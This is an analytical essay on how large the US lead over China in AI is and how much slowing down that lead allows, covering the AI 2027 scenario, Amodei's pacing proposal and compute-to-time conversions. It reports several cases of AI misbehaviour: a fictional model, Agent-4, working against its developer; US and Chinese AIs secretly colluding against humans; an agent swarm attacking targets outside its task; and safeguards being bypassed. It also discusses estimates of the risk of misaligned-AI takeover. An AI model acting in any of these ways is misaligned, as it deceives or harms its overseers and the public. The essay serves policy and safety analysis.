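With a doubling time of four months, a follower at half the leader's speed ends up about four months behind, and one at a quarter of the leader's speed ends up about eight months behind. If research speed rose with the square root of compute, a leader with sixteen times the follower's compute would be four times as fast, which gives the eight-month lag. If speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the lag would settle at 16 months. In all these cases, the gap in capability keeps growing.

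Diminishing returns can shrink the gap. If the leader runs out of improvements to find, the follower can close in without speeding up. If progress in the doubling example stopped at month 12, a follower on the same curve would be behind by 30 months of progress at the old rate at month 12, behind by 19 at month 15, and level by month 18.

Theft can cut the lag at once. A follower that steals a model's weights gets the model without having to understand or train it. If the model is good at AI research, it also speeds up the follower's own research. But the follower still has to build the next model itself, with whatever chips it has.

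A fixed lag therefore seems a better starting assumption than a fixed gap. To keep the gap fixed, a follower would need to match the leader's current speed, which would be hard with weaker AI researchers and fewer chips. If AI makes copying faster, most likely the lag will shorten somewhat and the gap will still widen.

### China's lag in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* assumes that in late 2025 other AI companies, both American and Chinese, are 3–9 months behind OpenBrain, its fictional American leader. It puts DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, about six months behind in early 2026. In reality, DeepSeek had released R1 only a month after OpenAI released o1, a model of similar ability. But Kokotajlo and Alexander, who wrote the scenario, think the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months.

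In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power and decides to pool much of it, but it still falls behind on methods. Its leaders want to steal OpenBrain's weights but expect to get only one chance, because OpenBrain would improve its security after a theft, so they have to choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one.

They wait, and in February 2027 steal Agent-2, a model that can triple OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress. The thieves use an insider's credentials to copy the weights in fragments from 25 servers in less than two hours.

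In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain by August. DeepCent's AI multiplies its pace of algorithmic progress by 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain, and the company advances at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less compute. China has also lost its last spy at OpenBrain, and the US has tightened its chip controls. In the ending where the race continues, the lag grows to three months by November.

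The lag falls by two-thirds, from six months to two, but the gap in progress grows. The multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress, which AI 2027 treats as about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from growth in compute, which doesn't speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress about 5 times as fast, and a multiplier of 25 makes it about 13 times as fast. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 to 25 over the summer, so a two-month lag in August amounts to between 10 and 26 months of progress at the old pace. The six-month lag of early 2026, when the multiplier was 1.5, amounted to at most 7.5 months.

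The lag also affects what the Americans decide. When evidence emerges that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company, managers hesitate to shut it down because DeepCent is just two months behind. In the ending where the race continues, China offers large concessions in November in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development, but OpenBrain's leaders persuade the president to refuse because the US is winning.

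In the alternative ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a safer model that speeds up research much less, and DeepCent begins to catch up. The president responds by shutting down the AI projects of five American rivals and selling most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

DeepCent was falling behind before the theft, so its two-month lag depends heavily on it. The scenario also gives DeepCent a tenth of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, half OpenBrain's share. In late 2026, China had not pooled its chips in this way, and the Institute for Progress put the leading American labs' advantage at about 16 to 1. A real Chinese lab would therefore probably be slower than DeepCent relative to the leader, unless the government organised a similar project very quickly.

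The authors have changed their forecasts several times since they published the scenario in April 2025. In it, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027, although their own median forecasts for this ranged from 2028 to 2030. They have since adopted a similar milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

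Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They did so partly because the length of coding task AI can handle seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 they had assumed. A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) arrives in December 2027 in *AI 2027*, while in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* it would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not acted.

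Kokotajlo also reported that events had been moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If everything in the scenario, including China's progress, slowed to that pace, DeepCent's two-month lag would become about three months, but the gap in capability would stay the same.

### Converting a compute advantage into time

Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the US has ten times as much compute as China. He estimates that this advantage equals a lead of one to two years, or half to one model generation (GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, is one generation).

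He doesn't show how he got this figure, but Leopold Aschenbrenner's growth rates give the same range. A June 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, also called *Situational awareness*, lists his expectation that the compute behind leading models would grow by half an order of magnitude a year (about threefold) and that better methods would add the same again. One audit found this pace "roughly supported". Together, the two make a tenfold increase in effective compute every year. The conversion is then:

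lag in years = log₁₀(compute ratio) ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would be one year behind. If methods did not improve at all, growth would be half as fast and the follower would be two years behind.

The formula also shows why a hardware lead is worth less time when research accelerates. If methods improved four times as fast while compute grew at its old rate, total growth would be 2.5 orders of magnitude a year, and a tenfold compute advantage would be worth just under five months. This assumes the follower gets every new method as soon as the leader does. If the leader kept its methods secret, the lag would be longer.

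Alexander's range is slightly above the Institute for Progress's estimate, which implies about 11 months for a tenfold advantage. Both are longer than the lag of four to eight months that most tests found in 2026. Distillation probably explains much of the difference. Alexander says China aims to use smuggled chips and stolen technology to keep the lag to one or two years instead of four or five, so Chinese labs were doing better than that.

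Aschenbrenner expected secret methods to give the US a lasting advantage. The scorecard marks this forecast "wrong" because DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.7-Max were only about three to six months behind. But people still did most of the research during the two years this verdict covers, so it is weaker evidence about a period when the leader's own models do most of it.

### Whether a small lead could be decisive

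A lead is decisive if the leader can use it to gain an advantage that the follower can't undo by catching up later. In the story *AI 2027*, American defence officials worry that a lead of six months in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Chinese officials fear that small differences in AI will soon mean critical differences in military strength.

Alexander's version of the argument depends on AI reaching superintelligence. He thinks China could do well with somewhat weaker models as long as AI remains an ordinary technology. But if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that level, China's strength in robots and drones would matter much less. With a six-month lag, the US would have superintelligence to itself for six months. If progress were faster, American AI could do more in those six months.

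In a 2026 report, the bank JPMorganChase argues that the time between a technical milestone and its geopolitical effects is shrinking faster than governments and companies are prepared for. It also warns decision-makers not to focus so much on fast-moving developments that they miss the slower parts of the competition.

Those slower parts are central to the opposing view, which is that countries benefit from AI mainly by using it. Recorded Future, a company that analyses security threats, concluded in 2025 that who benefits most would very likely depend more on how AI spreads through the economy than on innovation. It couldn't tell which country was ahead in adoption, though patents suggested that China led in many industries. It estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was shrinking.

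China's focus on spreading AI through its economy, which Chan also described to Congress, fits this view. Alexander calls the strategy "fast follow". China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production, and in the meantime it accepts weaker models and tries to apply them sooner. A slightly older model that helps run factories and pilot drones might be worth more than a better one that only answers questions.

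Slow adoption doesn't cancel a lead if both countries are equally slow. If each country needs 36 months to turn a new AI capability into working equipment, the country that gets the capability six months earlier also gets the equipment six months earlier. The follower overtakes only if it is more than six months faster at deployment, for example by taking 29 months instead of 36. China's manufacturing strength makes this plausible for drones and industrial robots. It would help much less with cyberattacks, which don't need new factories.

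The pace of industrial growth also limits the value of a short lead. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical economy of robots and automated factories that would double in size about once a year if it ran by itself. At that rate, a three-month head start would give the leader 19% more output than the follower at any given time, and a six-month head start would give it 41% more. These advantages are useful but not overwhelming. If the robot economy doubled every three months, a six-month head start would give the leader four times the follower's output, which could well be decisive.

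*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, depicts very fast AI progress but doesn't treat a lead of a few months as necessarily decisive. After China steals Agent-2, American cyberattacks do little immediate damage because China has disconnected its main AI site from outside networks. The US is three months ahead in November 2027, yet in 2029 both countries have large arsenals of new weapons and make a deal. China's AI is less advanced but still capable enough to bargain with its American counterpart, and the two systems secretly cooperate against humans.

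A lag of a few months is therefore unlikely to decide anything that depends on building factories or equipping an army, unless AI makes industry grow much faster than doubling every year. It could matter more in cyberwarfare, where a country can use a new model as soon as it has the chips to run it. The effect would depend partly on how well the other side had prepared its defences.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the team behind *AI 2027* now proposes that companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. The team also wants slower progress. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If progress to superintelligence were steady and took one year, a follower six months behind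 would have half of it still to go when the leader finished. If it took ten years, the follower would have only 5% to go.

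## How much slowing a lead of a few months would allow

Dario Amodei wants AI companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, but only by as much as American companies lead China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and he feared its progress could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also concerned by an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He worried that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

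In a passage quoted by Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian states, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he agreed with the argument that China would "just jump ahead" if the US held itself back, calling it "absolutely correct".

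### The subtraction behind the claim

The claim amounts to a simple formula:

lead afterwards = lead now − delay

The delay is the number of months of progress a lab gives up. A lab that stops for three months gives up three months of progress, and so does one that works at half speed for six months. If American labs lead by six months, the most likely figure from the 2026 tests, they could stop for six months, work at half speed for a year, or work at 80% of full speed for two and a half years before Chinese labs caught up.

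Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A six-month lead would not allow that much delay. His plan therefore combines slowing down at home with tighter chip controls, action against distillation and, eventually, global coordination.

The formula assumes that Chinese labs would continue at the same speed whatever American labs did. If Chinese labs get part of their progress from American models and methods, a slowdown in the US would slow them too, and the lead would shrink by less than the delay.

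### ChinaTalk's two kinds of slowdown

A ChinaTalk article of 3 December 2026 considered how two kinds of American policy would affect Chinese AI. One would restrict what labs can use, such as compute or AI agents that automate research. The other would let labs keep building but make them test new models for longer before release. The article concluded that the US could probably regulate on its own without losing its lead.

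Restrictions on compute or automated research would shrink the lead, because American models would improve more slowly while Chinese labs kept all their chips. But each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so labs lose less ground than the size of the cut suggests. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, halving the American labs' compute would set them back 3.25 months, about half of the present lead. Cutting it to a quarter would set them back 6.5 months and erase the lead. The lead would probably shrink less than this, because Chinese labs would have less left to copy as they caught up.

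The effect of restricting automated research is harder to estimate. METR's tentative figures imply that without AI's help Anthropic would work at 1.2 times its old pace, instead of the current two times. A complete ban on automated research would then slow the company by 40%, a loss of nearly five months of progress over a year. Chinese labs would gain that much ground only if they were moving as fast as Anthropic does now. If they were still moving at the old pace, Anthropic would remain slightly faster even under the ban.

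ChinaTalk expects that if American labs waited longer to release their models, the true gap would stay roughly the same or perhaps widen, because Chinese labs can't learn from models they can't use. As an example, it assumes that following the US is worth about six months of progress to China. If American labs held each model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from.

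Even a weaker dependence on American releases would make a difference. Suppose the lead is seven months, and Chinese labs lose half a month of progress for each month that American labs hold their models back. If American labs waited an extra six months, the Chinese labs would end up three months behind where they would otherwise have been. The American lead in released models would shrink from seven months to four, but the lead in models the labs have built would grow to ten.

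Delaying a model's release would also block some ways of copying it that defences against distillation leave open. Chinese resellers called "transfer stations" offer access to Claude through servers abroad, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Even when a company hides a model's reasoning, users can see many of the model's actions, such as editing files and running tests. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. None of these methods works on a model that only its developer can use, though spies could still steal the weights.

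Delaying releases would do little to reduce the risk that most concerns Amodei. A lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so capabilities would keep growing at the same rate. ChinaTalk acknowledges this and does not count release delays as pacing, but suggests combining them with restrictions on inputs.

Slowing down could also be expensive, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. ChinaTalk expects American labs to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese competitors.

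### A lead in compute instead of months

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) also concludes that the US has room to slow down, but bases this more on America's advantage in chips than on Chinese dependence. Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, argues that a lead of several years in compute matters more than a lead of a few months in research. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.

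Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times its rival's compute does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. An American lab with that advantage in compute could use up its lead and still match its Chinese rival's pace of research with about 29% of its compute, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers. If it spent twice as much compute on research as the Chinese lab, it would pull ahead again and still have over 40% of its compute left.

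Parrack also thinks the US would have an advantage in using AI even if the two countries' models were equally good. If China put half its compute into research and the US matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in the economy and the military. That treats each country as a single project. If three American labs each used as much compute for research as China, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

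Parrack's figures fit poorly with ChinaTalk's argument, which uses a ratio of 16 to 1 between the two countries' leading labs. At 3.25 months per doubling, a ratio of 3.5 to 1 would put Chinese labs just under six months behind without any distillation. Their current lag is about six months, so their own compute would explain nearly all of it. Their speed would then barely depend on America's, and the simple subtraction would be about right. The US could still slow down under Parrack's argument, but it would have to rely on having more chips.

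Ryan Greenblatt, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, similarly suggested using extra compute for safety. But he doubted that even cutting compute by a factor of five to ten would gain many months once AI had fully automated research, which is when a slowdown might be most needed.

He also warned that the strongest attackers could easily steal models from AI companies. Parrack agrees that theft could erase much of the lead overnight, and sees this as a reason to slow down, because companies need time to improve their security.

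Slowing down might delay progress less than the subtraction implies. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, the net delay would be smaller, and perhaps zero. The evidence for this is limited because it comes from one company, and careful labs can have failed training runs too.

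### What Chinese labs could gain in the meantime

Chinese labs could get more chips during a US slowdown. At the Institute for Progress's rate, doubling their compute while American compute stayed the same would cut their lag by 3.25 months, even if the US gave up nothing else. Parrack says the argument for pacing could break down if, for example, export controls fail or China pools its compute when the US can't.

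The chip rental rule of November 2026 makes a quick doubling less likely. But tightening controls is risky for the US. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which the US needs for missiles and drones. American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

Qian thinks China's other advantages are unlikely to matter during a slowdown. Some well-known researchers have returned to China, but 87 of a group of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. China also doesn't have much more text to train on, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and labs in both countries train largely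 on the same internet.

A more serious possibility is that Chinese labs would respond to a shortage of new American models by relying more on their own data and training. A later American slowdown would then affect them less, so we could learn little from a short slowdown about how they would respond to a long one.

### What different leads are said to buy

Greenblatt gave one of the few estimates of how risk changes with the size of a lead. He put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40%. If Anthropic were the leading company and had a three-month lead to use for caution, he thought the risk would still be perhaps 20%. With a lead of two or three years, "spent well on safety", he thought the risk would be substantially lower, but he gave no number.

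Those figures are guesses, and they concern one company's lead over all its rivals, including American ones. A six-month national lead does not allow any single company to slow down for six months. If Anthropic slowed down alone, OpenAI or Google could overtake it long before a Chinese lab did. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he says governments may need to give them limited antitrust exemptions to do so.

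Anthropic's delay so far is much shorter. On 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called the delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of China. Six weeks is about 12–23% of a 6–12 month lead.

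The company has partly explained how it will use the time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This work is useful, but it doesn't show how much a six-week delay lowers the risk of losing control of a future model.

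Anthropic will also wait 14 days before doing research on future models with any model that advances the frontier, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60–90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the 14-day offer inadequate and compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows down slightly when he needs to stop.

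Häggström supposed, optimistically in his view, that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Waiting 14 days per generation would add up to 12 weeks, and waiting 60–90 days to 12–18 months. The longer waits could use up the whole lead over China if each day of waiting meant a day of lost progress. The actual loss would be smaller because staff could continue their research with older models.

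In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic said the US and its allies might "lock in" a much larger lead, of 12–24 months, if they tightened chip controls and stopped large-scale distillation. That would cover Amodei's extra year or two if the US were willing to use up the whole lead. But the estimate depends on a set of policies, some of which the US had only begun to adopt by December.

Even a lead of a few months can help defenders secure computer systems. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview before a general release, and Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Defenders need enough time to find and repair known kinds of flaws, which is a much better defined task than making a future superintelligence safe.

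Many proposed safety rules would use up far less time. Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by "maybe 1-2%". If that means 2% of American progress, the delay would be about a week a year, and it would take 25 years to use up a six-month lead. His estimate is a reasonable answer to people who say any regulation would hand victory to China, but it does not cover a long pause or a 90-day wait for each new model.

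### Whether any lead would feel large enough

Qian argues that a larger lead may not make the US more willing to slow down. Several people in Washington told Qian that stricter controls on China would make pacing more comfortable, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead the US needed to be. Amodei gave no threshold either, writing that the lead should be "as large as possible".

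Qian blames a group of beliefs for leading people to treat each sign of Chinese strength as a reason not to regulate. These beliefs concern talent, electricity, data, sales, the popularity of open-weight models and the spread of AI through the economy. People who think China is ahead in these areas may see the lead at the frontier as America's only advantage and want to keep every month of it. Benchmarks showing that Chinese models were still well behind would not reassure them.

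In terms of the subtraction, policymakers want to keep part of the lead in reserve:

acceptable delay = lead − reserve

A country with a six-month lead that insists on keeping three months of it can slow down by three months. If the lead grows to 14 months but officials then decide they need to keep 11, they can still slow down by only three. Qian expects officials to keep increasing the lead they hold in reserve as long as nobody specifies what the reserve is for.

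In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the US needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. The answers could differ greatly depending on what the lead is for. A lead of a few months might be enough to patch software before others get a model that can attack it, but would do less to deter a country with more factories.

Trump refused to slow down in September even though he said the US was ahead, which supports Qian's argument. But three months earlier, when the lead was no larger, the White House had asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Officials may accept a delay more readily when a particular model worries them than when they are asked to choose a safe lead in advance.

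### How China sees pacing

Chinese commentators have described Amodei's proposal as a way to hold China back. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* quotes the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its access to chips and models. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models.

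China Daily made a similar accusation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper said Anthropic's call was meant "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable policies at home and keep investors interested.

Part of this case is true, although Global Times and China Daily are state-run newspapers with their own reasons to make it. Amodei wrote that his proposed measures would slow China's progress enough to "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. A limit on American research would not contain China by itself, but he has tied it to chip controls that would.

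These measures may also make an agreement harder to reach. Anthropic believes safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the US has a large lead. China Daily argues that treating AI as a zero-sum contest makes cooperation harder, but it supports joint work on risks neither country can manage alone. Chinese standards authorities also recognise that AI may escape human control, so there is some shared ground.

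### Slowing down together

If both countries gave up the same amount of progress, the lead would stay the same, so a slowdown of a year or two would be possible even with a six-month lead. Alexander points out that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for an international treaty that China would also sign.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to mean a pause that China doesn't join, and asks Amodei to say whether he would want one that included everyone. thezvi also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if China had to advance the frontier by itself.

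The main practical difficulty is secret cheating, which Amodei says any agreement with an authoritarian government must address. Suppose both countries agree to stop, but Chinese labs secretly continue at full speed. If the US finds out after four months and restarts immediately, its six-month lead will have shrunk to two months. If it takes eight months, Chinese labs will be two months ahead. A lead is therefore useful even in a mutual slowdown, because it gives the US time to discover a violation before Chinese labs overtake it.

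A country that secretly broke a deal would probably develop AI more slowly than it could in the open, because large data centres are hard to hide. Greenblatt thinks the two countries could verify and enforce a deal, though this would be substantially harder than for the easiest arms control treaties. He thinks it would be very easy to enforce a deal in which each side destroyed a large fraction of its compute. If both destroyed the same fraction, the ratio of their compute would stay the same, but both would progress more slowly.

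Verification is already difficult within the US. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to thezvi, they have not fully kept this promise, because they also want to protect their intellectual property. A Chinese inspector in an American lab, or an American inspector in a Chinese lab, would face much stronger resistance.

China might not accept an equal slowdown, because it would preserve the American lead. A Chinese government that expected to catch up would have little reason to agree, but one that expected to fall further behind, or was seriously worried about losing control of AI, might prefer a deal to an unrestricted race.

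### What open weights change

Open-weight releases limit how long an American delay can prevent misuse. Anthropic points out that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Suppose an American lab finishes a model that can carry out dangerous cyberattacks and holds it back for nine months. If a Chinese lab releases the weights of an equally capable model after six months, the last three months of the delay give the public little protection.

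If the best Chinese models stayed closed, their developers could block dangerous requests and monitor customers, though the protection might still be weak. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. Companies can improve a closed model's safeguards over time, but they can't do this for copies people have already downloaded.

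Closed models would also make China's progress harder to follow. Government testers can download an open-weight model and test it privately, but they can't do this with a model that a Chinese lab uses only internally. American officials who knew less about the size of the US lead would probably want to keep more of it in reserve. Greater secrecy could therefore make the US less willing to slow down, though it could also reduce misuse.

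An American slowdown might delay Chinese open models too. mtslive's *America First* argues that coordination between American labs would plausibly slow open models elsewhere while preserving the American lead, but calls this speculation. The argument depends on the same uncertain estimate of how much Chinese labs gain from following American ones.

### Delays for leads of 3, 7 and 14 months

Let *s* be the number of months of progress that Chinese labs lose for each month American labs give up. The longest delay before the lead disappears is then:

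longest delay = lead ÷ (1 − *s*)

If China's speed doesn't depend on America's, *s* is 0 and the longest delay equals the lead. The table also uses *s* = 0.5, loosely based on the estimate that distillation removes about half the lead that American compute would otherwise give. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because that estimate concerns how far behind Chinese labs are, and nobody has measured how they respond to an American slowdown.

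| Lag of Chinese labs | Longest delay, independent speed | Longest delay, *s* = 0.5 | Lead after a six-month delay, independent speed | Lead after a six-month delay, *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | China 3 months ahead | None |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 8 months | 11 months |

The table assumes that both countries would otherwise progress at the same steady speed. If the leader had recently been accelerating, a follower still moving at the old speed would take longer than its lag to catch up. The table also assumes that the US uses up its entire lead. If the US kept three months in reserve, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of four months with independent speeds, or eight months with *s* = 0.5.

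The 28-month figure is too optimistic. ChinaTalk expects a lag of about 14 months if Chinese labs can't benefit from following American ones, and in that case an American slowdown would hardly affect their speed. The realistic delay for that row is therefore close to 14 months, the same as for a seven-month lag with *s* = 0.5. Cutting off distillation would lengthen the US lead, but Chinese labs would then slow down less when American labs did.
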